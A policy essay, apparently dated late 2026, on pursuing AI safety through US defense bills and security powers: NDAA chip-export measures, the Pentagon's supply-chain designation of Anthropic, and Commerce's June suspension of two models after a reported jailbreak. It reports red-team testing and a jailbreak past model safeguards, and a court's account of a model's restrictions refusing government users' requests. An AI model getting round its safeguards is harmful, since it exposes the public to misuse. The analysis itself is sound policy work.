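More amendments come on the floor. House members often file over a thousand, and the Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls, decides which get a vote. Senate leaders usually gather the uncontroversial ones into a package, and a single determined senator can hold up the whole package. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that AI OVERWATCH went into the bill in July. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes a move that month to add it along with two other chip measures.

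The House then passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Democrats overwhelmingly voted against it because of the Iran war, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. In mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's text, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

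An attached measure is most likely to fail at the next stage. By custom rather than law, the armed services negotiators don't accept a provision from another committee's territory unless that committee's leaders agree. They follow the custom because they want other committees to respect their territory in return. A chairman can therefore block a measure without holding a vote or giving a public reason.

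In the clearest example, from 2023, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to make American investors notify the government when they put money into Chinese AI, chips and several other technologies. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on particular companies, and the measure was dropped from the final bill. Congress took another two years to enact investment rules of this kind. In 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, held the equivalent position on chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Scott gave the last approval needed.

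The chairman and the senior minority member of each armed services committee negotiate a single text of the defense bill. Lobbyists know who these four are, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) is addressed to Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. In recent years the four have mostly skipped a formal conference. Instead, their staff settle the text in private and one of the four introduces it as a new bill, as Rogers did in December 2026.

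Before the defense bill's text is final, the White House can threaten a veto or, more easily, ask party leaders to drop a provision. If they agree, no member has to cast a recorded vote against a popular measure.

Both chambers vote on the final NDAA as a whole, usually with no chance to amend it. A large majority for the bill is therefore very weak evidence of how many members support any particular AI provision. Committee votes and votes on standalone bills are much better evidence.

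### What earlier defense bills carried

| Fiscal year | Main AI measures | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | National Security Commission on AI; new export-control law | 359–54 | 87–10 |
| 2021 | National AI Initiative Act | 335–78, then 322–87 to override a veto | 84–13, then 81–13 to override |
| 2026 | AI rules for the Pentagon; limits on investment in Chinese technology | 312–112 | 77–20 |

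The fiscal 2019 bill, which Trump signed in August 2018, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Leaders of six congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and Jason Matheny was a member.

The commission had no power to compel action, but it gave Congress draft legislation along with its recommendations, which made them convenient for busy committees to use. Its final report, in March 2021, urged the US government to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced lithography machines out of China. The MATCH Act, one of the chip bills of 2026, addressed the same problem.

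AI safety advocates can't claim much credit for the commission's creation. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the bill for it in March 2018, almost a year before CSET opened. Advocates had more opportunity to influence the commission's work afterwards, through Matheny among others, though its report focused mainly on competition with China.

The National AI Initiative Act, which passed as part of the fiscal 2021 defense bill, had little to do with defense. It came from the House Science Committee and set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in January 2023. The same defense bill authorised the subsidies for chip factories that Congress funded two years later through the CHIPS and Science Act.

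Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill in December 2020 because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits and because it would rename bases honoring Confederate officers. Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term. The AI provisions, to which he had no particular objection, became law with the rest of the bill. Trump probably would not have vetoed a separate AI research bill, but Congress might never have passed one.

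The fiscal 2026 bill, signed in December 2025, came closest to addressing the concerns of AI safety advocates. It ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and to consider how the military should adopt and oversee such systems. It also required a common way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, security standards for their suppliers, and the removal of DeepSeek's products from Pentagon systems. The bill finally put limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips into statute.

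Most of these measures set up a body to study something, asked for a voluntary standard, or set rules for what the Pentagon buys. Purchasing rules are especially easy to attach because they plainly belong in a defense bill. In 2026, for example, Representative Darin LaHood got the House to approve a ban on Pentagon purchases of certain silicon carbide semiconductors made in China (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Before 2026, defense bills had imposed unwelcome requirements on AI companies mainly through the 2018 export-control law, under which BIS writes the actual rules. No measure in the table requires a frontier developer to test a model before selling it to the public.

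### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

In 2025 senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, tried to use the defense bill to make chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included their proposal, the GAIN AI Act, in the defense bill it passed in October by 77 votes to 20. The House bill had no similar provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

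Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group concerned with AI safety, campaigned for the measure. Microsoft, which stood to get chips sooner, also endorsed it. Nvidia objected that sales to China did not leave American customers short of chips, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang came to Washington on 3 December 2025 to see Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. The final text of the defense bill, released on 7 December, omitted the GAIN AI Act. The next day, the administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

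Faisal says Nvidia had the White House's backing in this campaign. Banks later told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to kill the measure and pressure him to give it up. Banks was not a neutral witness, but no one disputes that the measure was dropped without either chamber voting on whether to remove it, even though it had sponsors in both parties and had already passed the Senate.

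The GAIN AI Act is an awkward case for the policy-leverage defense, whose fourth premise is that support in both parties lets a measure win approval and survive. The act had that support but failed because the outcome ultimately depended on a few negotiators and a president who wanted to sell chips.

### Three chip bills in 2026

Banks followed with a stronger measure, AI OVERWATCH. GAIN AI would have let Nvidia sell chips to China after American buyers had bought what they wanted, whereas AI OVERWATCH would forbid the most valuable sales outright.

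For at least 18 months, according to Faisal, the version of AI OVERWATCH agreed in early December would stop China and other countries of concern from buying Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. The bill would also deal with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers, using language that Senator Dave McCormick supported. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to stop a licence.

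Congress would struggle to use the bill's power to block export licences. The bill borrows from the procedure for foreign arms sales, under which Congress has to pass a resolution of disapproval that the president can veto. Stopping a licence that the president wants would therefore take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Congress has never blocked an arms sale in this way. It came closest in 2019, when both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. An administration would still have to disclose a sale 30 days before it happened, which could be embarrassing, and Nvidia's Chinese customers would have to wait.

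To address smuggling, the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department write rules for keeping track of advanced AI chips abroad, either by tracing their location or by monitoring inventories. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a server whose position is known and time the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia but always replies too slowly to a server in Singapore, it would warrant an inspection. The method doesn't locate the chip precisely, and a smuggler could try to disconnect it, so a regulator would also have to treat a failure to reply as suspicious.

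Of the three bills, this one offers the most for AI safety in general. A working way to locate chips would help against smuggling, one of the two largest gaps in the existing controls. It would also help two governments verify any agreement they might make to limit AI.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give their governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. An earlier draft would have banned the servicing of restricted tools in China, but the negotiated version would allow it with permission from the US Commerce Department. These machines need constant expert maintenance, so the change could be large or trivial depending on how often the department grants permission.

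Support for chip limits in 2026 crossed party lines. Warren and Banks both backed all three bills. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill on renting chips, by 369 to 22. These votes are much better evidence for the fourth premise than the totals in the table, because members were voting almost entirely on chips.

In July 2026 the chip measures had more bipartisan support than the defense bill meant to carry them. The 216–212 House vote on the bill understates how many members would accept a final text. In 2025 the House passed its own version by only 231 to 196, then passed the negotiated version three months later by 312 to 112. But a defense bill that nearly fails over a war is a less dependable vehicle than advocates expected when they started using it.

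### The text of 8 December

The House published the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The text contains two restrictions on chip exports, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, which include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. Total shipments of certain other chips to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to users in the United States.

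The refusal rule matches the central part of AI OVERWATCH. RIA's report does not mention the Chip Security Act or the MATCH Act, though it would be surprising if either had been dropped entirely, because congressional leaders had agreed a few days earlier to include all three bills.

The 50 percent cap closely resembles a condition that BIS attached to H200 sales in January. Putting it in a statute would stop a president from raising it without Congress, but would also mean that Congress had accepted sales below the cap. In 2025 the sponsors of GAIN AI had wanted Chinese buyers to be served last. A year later Congress was close to allowing them to buy up to half the American volume, provided BIS approved the licences. Accepting sales of the older chips in exchange for a firm ban on the newer ones may be reasonable, since Blackwell chips are far better for training large models.

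The ban might not last long either. If it runs for only the minimum of 18 months and Trump signs the bill in December 2026, it will expire in June 2028, before the next president takes office. Congress could extend it in a later defense bill, but the sponsors would have to get past the same chairmen and lobbyists.

When the defense bill's text came out, neither chamber had passed it, and the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. Smith reports that the two chambers seemed to be planning different packages. The Senate wanted to combine the defense bill with several others, including a stopgap measure to fund the government after 11 December, while the House had kept the funding measure separate. If the chambers pass different packages, the negotiators will have to meet again, and Nvidia will have another chance to ask for changes.

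Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted more military spending and support for the Iran war. That is probably right, but Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, and in 2026 he said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that House Republicans tied to the defense bill in July. The December text of the defense bill has no division named after that act.

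### Why 2026 went differently

The obvious explanation is the controversy that began in November. In Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said Congress had become more likely to act because of news that Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus in Congress for limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Scott gave his approval three weeks after that, shortly before opening a hearing with Huang as the witness.

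But the controversy can't explain how the measures got as far as they did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH ten months before the news broke, and the chip measures were already part of the defense-bill fight in July. By late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them, as Mills reports, and Warren was publicly warning about Nvidia's influence. GAIN AI was in roughly the same position at that point in 2025. The news could still have affected whether the lobbying worked again.

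Years of advocacy best explain why Congress had export legislation ready to pass in November 2026. Congress rarely drafts a complicated export law in the four weeks between a scandal and a deadline. This time it already had finished bills, sponsors in both parties who had lost once before, and outside groups that knew which offices to call. Some of those groups work on AI safety, but a good part of the push came from members who were concerned about China and would have wanted chip limits even if nobody had ever worried about losing control of AI.

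There is little direct evidence that alarm about the abilities of AI models changed votes, though the timing also fits that explanation, since Feith had cited Anthropic's Mythos to senators in June. In public, the sponsors mostly talked about China's access to chips, smuggling, and Nvidia. If members were privately frightened by what the models could do, one might have expected them to attach something like the FRONTIER Act to the defense bill as well.

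Commercial changes also made agreement easier. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling H200s there under licence, although sales of less advanced chips there still brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. On 30 November it announced that it would require certain cloud customers abroad to use software that can track its processors for government audits, which is close to what the Chip Security Act would mandate. At the hearing, Banks asked how Huang could now support a measure like the one Nvidia had fought a year before. The administration had also shifted its position with its November rule on rented chips.

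Most likely, advocates and China hawks got the bills into position, and the controversy then made it harder for a chairman or the White House to take them out quietly. Nobody can know what would have happened without the controversy. On 3 December, when it was at its height, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports tighter rules, told Marketplace there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected concessions on both sides. If a supporter put the chances no higher than that at the height of the controversy, they were presumably a good deal lower in October.

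This offers defenders of the strategy some comfort, since even Leicht concedes that being prepared for a shock is a sensible political plan. But it also makes 2026 weak evidence that patient work with security-minded members of Congress reliably produces law. Most of the same conditions held in 2025, and the effort failed.

### The case against doing it this way

Some opponents object to the measures themselves. Mario Ottero of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, argued in March 2026 that a congressional veto over chip licences would damage the companies it was supposed to protect. In the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), Ottero writes that leading American chipmakers earn about two-thirds of their revenue abroad, which pays for research. Nvidia alone spent more than $12 billion on research and development in 2025. If Congress makes sales unpredictable, Ottero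 argues, foreign customers will look for other suppliers, and China will push its own chips harder.

The revenue figure covers sales to every foreign country, while AI OVERWATCH concerns a short list of adversaries, and Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from the largest of them. The direct loss should therefore be much smaller than the two-thirds figure suggests. Ottero's point about unpredictability is stronger, because a 30-day review in Congress could turn any licence into a political fight. Ottero would rather rely on hearings, classified briefings and the existing review process, but Congress had all of those in December 2025 and they did not stop the H200 decision.

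Others object to using the defense bill for AI policy. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, asked for a "clean" bill, without measures that could harm the AI chip industry. The general argument for a clean bill is that disputes over attached measures can delay a bill that soldiers depend on. This argument gained some support in July 2026, when House Republicans tied the defense bill to a voting law that didn't have the votes to pass the Senate. The chip measures don't seem to have caused any comparable delay, though they needed a chairman's approval five days before the text came out.

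I think a more serious complaint is that people outside the negotiation can see so little of it. Members had a day to read 4,110 pages before the Rules Committee's planned meeting. AI OVERWATCH had at least been through a public committee vote in January. The softer rule on servicing chipmaking machines came out of private talks, and no member had to vote for it or explain it.

The bundle also forces members to cast a single vote on unrelated issues. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on House Armed Services, said in July that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war". A Democrat who agreed with Smith about Iran and with Banks about chips could not vote for both positions. AI safety measures can therefore fail because of a war, or pass along with policies that many of their supporters detest.

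Opponents of AI safety advocates can also use the defense bill. In late 2025, while Nvidia was working to get the GAIN AI Act removed, Republican House leaders looked for a way to add federal preemption of state AI laws. Preemption could have blocked laws like California's SB 53 with no federal safety rules in exchange. Safety groups, state officials and members of both parties objected, and on 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the leadership would look for another place to put it. The informal vetoes that kept the GAIN AI Act, which advocates supported, out of the bill that month had also protected the state laws.

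## When security powers were used against AI developers

In 2026, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department each used a security law against Anthropic, an American AI developer. Advocates of pursuing AI safety through national-security institutions had no say in either decision. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* points out that Anthropic had long lobbied Washington for strict export controls.

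### The dispute over military use

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

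*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the arrangement broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance lawmakers had never anticipated.

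Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to the military and designate the company a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

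Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In his post, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", the movement with close ties to CSET's main funder.

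### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal in March under two statutes. Their wording is similar, but the differences turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense bill for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
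| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the government backed away from the claim. The remaining rationale was the government's distrust of Anthropic, which the memo blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

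The government's other conduct suggested little fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that they were "very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, her ruling permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

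In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

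Lin's account makes what appear to be the same incidents look minor. The refusals she discusses happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how the department had used Claude.

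Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a serious argument for the Pentagon, because a commander needs to know whether software will refuse an order. But the Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The designation went further and, according to MeriTalk, stopped contractors from using Claude in their defense work.

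Judges are often reluctant to overrule the military on security matters. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Anthropic puts the harm at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

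On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. The court had not decided by 20 November. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, and it said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Lin's ruling struck down the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties.

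AI safety advocates did not write either statute, and the Pentagon would probably have wanted Claude without restrictions whatever the advocates did. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning should worry anyone who hopes that security institutions will make AI safer, because the court counted the restrictions a developer builds into its model as part of the risk the model poses. Hegseth had told Anthropic that his other suppliers never raised such concerns, and those suppliers now have a legal reason not to start raising them.

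The reasoning could also apply to almost any developer. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" when the court heard the case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can fully predict what any frontier model will do, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint, that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

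Michael, whose memo Lin found so thin, now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department's action was quicker and affected far more people. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. In the weeks before, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped the company look for ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this work took thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

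In Rasser's account, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the NSA had also raised concerns.

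Rasser calls Amazon a competitor, and Amazon does develop its own AI models. But it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so its motives are hard to guess.

Most export controls begin as published rules, but BIS can also send a particular company a notice, often called an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because the risk of diversion to certain uses is unacceptable. VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* explains that the June order was unusual because it applied to an online service, whereas export orders typically cover chips, servers or other equipment. According to HEAL Security, Commerce had never used this power against a commercially available AI model.

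Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

The letter did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and outsiders could not check its account. In late July, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had validated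 Amazon's claim.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fable 5 returned gradually. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was cleared for release to US organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

On 1 July Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that the administration had extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though they did not say what form this took. A request to delay a release would be much weaker than a licence requirement, but either would suggest that officials had motives beyond a grudge against Anthropic.

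### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, the same law that supports the chip controls. Sending a chip to China is plainly an export. But when someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model may stay on a server in Virginia while only the answer is sent to France. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that makes the point that the software never leaves the country.

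Export law also recognises "deemed exports". Under this rule, an American company that shows restricted blueprints to a foreign engineer in Texas has exported them to the engineer's home country. The rule helps the government much more with Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might see the inner workings of a model, than with ordinary users, who see only what the model writes.

The government would have a better argument if it focused on the models' answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, written before the shutdown, argues that existing law covers controlled technical information whether a person or a machine produced it. For a closed model, the exporter would be the company that runs it. The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four American developers, and every one produced information that the government would probably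 control about at least one category of weapon. On this theory, Anthropic might need a licence before Fable 5 told a foreigner how to build a missile guidance system. Requiring a licence for every answer, including help with homework, would go much further.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". One possible source was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, from that law. If a model's answers count as informational materials, officials can't use the law to block them. But the Treasury has traditionally applied the exemption to works that already exist, and a model writes its answers on request.

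Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February decision against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that Congress clearly gave it power over exports, but that reply would depend on whether a conversation with a model is an export.

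The lawsuit does not appear to have settled any of this. Commerce lifted the licence requirement a week after Legion filed, and courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force. Officials could send another developer the same kind of letter, and the law would be as uncertain as it was in June.

### How defenders and critics read the shutdown

Defenders of the security route can point out that no other American institution could have acted so fast. California's SB 53 does not let an official switch off a model. A court would have required evidence first, and the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier relied on developers to volunteer. If the jailbreak had let criminals attack hospitals, stopping them within a day would have justified a good deal of legal untidiness. This time the export power also applied directly to an American frontier developer.

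However, the order worked as an off switch partly by accident, because it applied only to foreigners and Anthropic could not check nationality. If it had been able to, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5, and American staff could have kept running both models inside the company. An order limited to foreigners is nearly useless to an advocate who fears loss of control, since a model that escapes its developers is just as dangerous if they are American.

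The order may even have made the jailbreak harder to fix, because it kept some of the company's engineers away from the faulty model. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the engineers. That conclusion is probably too strong, because many of those people are citizens or permanent residents.

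Critics object most to how officials reached the decision. Rasser argues that "private, unvalidated corporate claims" determined what happened to the public. CAISI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, but in his account it played no part in the decision. As a result of the decision, users suddenly lost a service they depended on. Legion told the court that the loss was eroding its viability as a business. Bloomfield and Gordon add that the order stopped sales everywhere, not only to China.

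Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier models, because every safeguard in use is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Some safety advocates might welcome such a halt, but they would presumably want it to last longer than 18 days and have a firmer basis than a letter.

Commentators also disagreed about the motive. Jacobin describes one group that saw retaliation for Anthropic's limits on military use, and another that thought the company was getting the regulation it had asked for. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, since Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". But Rasser argues that, whatever the motive, even a sound technical case needed a proper process.

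### Proposals for a better power

The claim that Anthropic got what it asked for rests mainly on an essay Amodei published in June, days before the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser say he reversed the company's long-standing position and endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models. He modeled the proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. They add that the administration then "invoked exactly that authority" against Anthropic.

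It did not, because no such authority existed. Lutnick's letter specified no test that Fable 5 could pass, whereas a drug company knows roughly what evidence it has to provide. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to study technological competition, so his criticism comes from within the national-security community. He wants Congress to create an independent agency that can judge whether a model is dangerous, and to pass a separate, narrow law on what the government may do about it. He argues that without the law, officials will keep using emergency powers that don't fit the problem, and that without the agency they will act on findings nobody has checked.

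The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly while the developer carried out its own tests. If somebody reported an acute threat from a model, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to get independent validation and publish its reasons in a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Courts could review the result. The remedy would depend on the finding:

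| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release with conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review involving other agencies |

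Anthropic's description of the Amazon jailbreak would place it in the top row of the table, but Commerce treated it as though it belonged in the bottom row. Rasser's scheme would have given someone with the right expertise three days to determine whether Anthropic or Commerce was right.

Three days sounds short when developers test their own models for months. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking one claim against what it learned in its earlier review. Three days seems reasonable for a jailbreak, which a tester can try to reproduce in an afternoon. The limit would work less well for a report that a model was deceiving its developers, because even the company might need weeks to understand what it had found.

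Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which he says has about 30 staff. He recommends that Congress, not industry fees, fund it with $100 million a year. He also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders. Fixed terms may protect the leaders less than he hopes, since Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 before their terms ended.

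House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on the day Rasser's essay appeared. The bill would instead leave the power to suspend a model with the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June letter.

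## What the strategy cost in credibility

In February 2026, when Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind effective altruism, people in Washington had already been arguing about the movement's influence there for more than two years. The argument became public in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

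### Who paid the fellows

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report for Fortune. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics saw a conflict of interest. They also feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

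Lazzaro called the influence covert, although Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names, their hosts and the cost. Lazzaro also noted that federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. But a constituent who met a fellow in a Senate office would have had no obvious way to know who paid the fellow, whereas a registered lobbyist has to name a client.

The placements show that fellows had access, but Lazzaro gives no example of a provision that a fellow wrote or removed. The sums were small by Washington standards. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellows. Comparing spending slightly understates the fellows' access, because a fellow spends a year working in an office that a lobbyist would visit only for a meeting.

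Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship, answered the critics that November. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had always run it independently of Open Philanthropy, and that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes quite critical of them. He mentioned one fellow's project on auditing AI tools for equity, which does not concern long-term risk. He also said his organisation, Horizon, needed to raise money from a wide range of sources.

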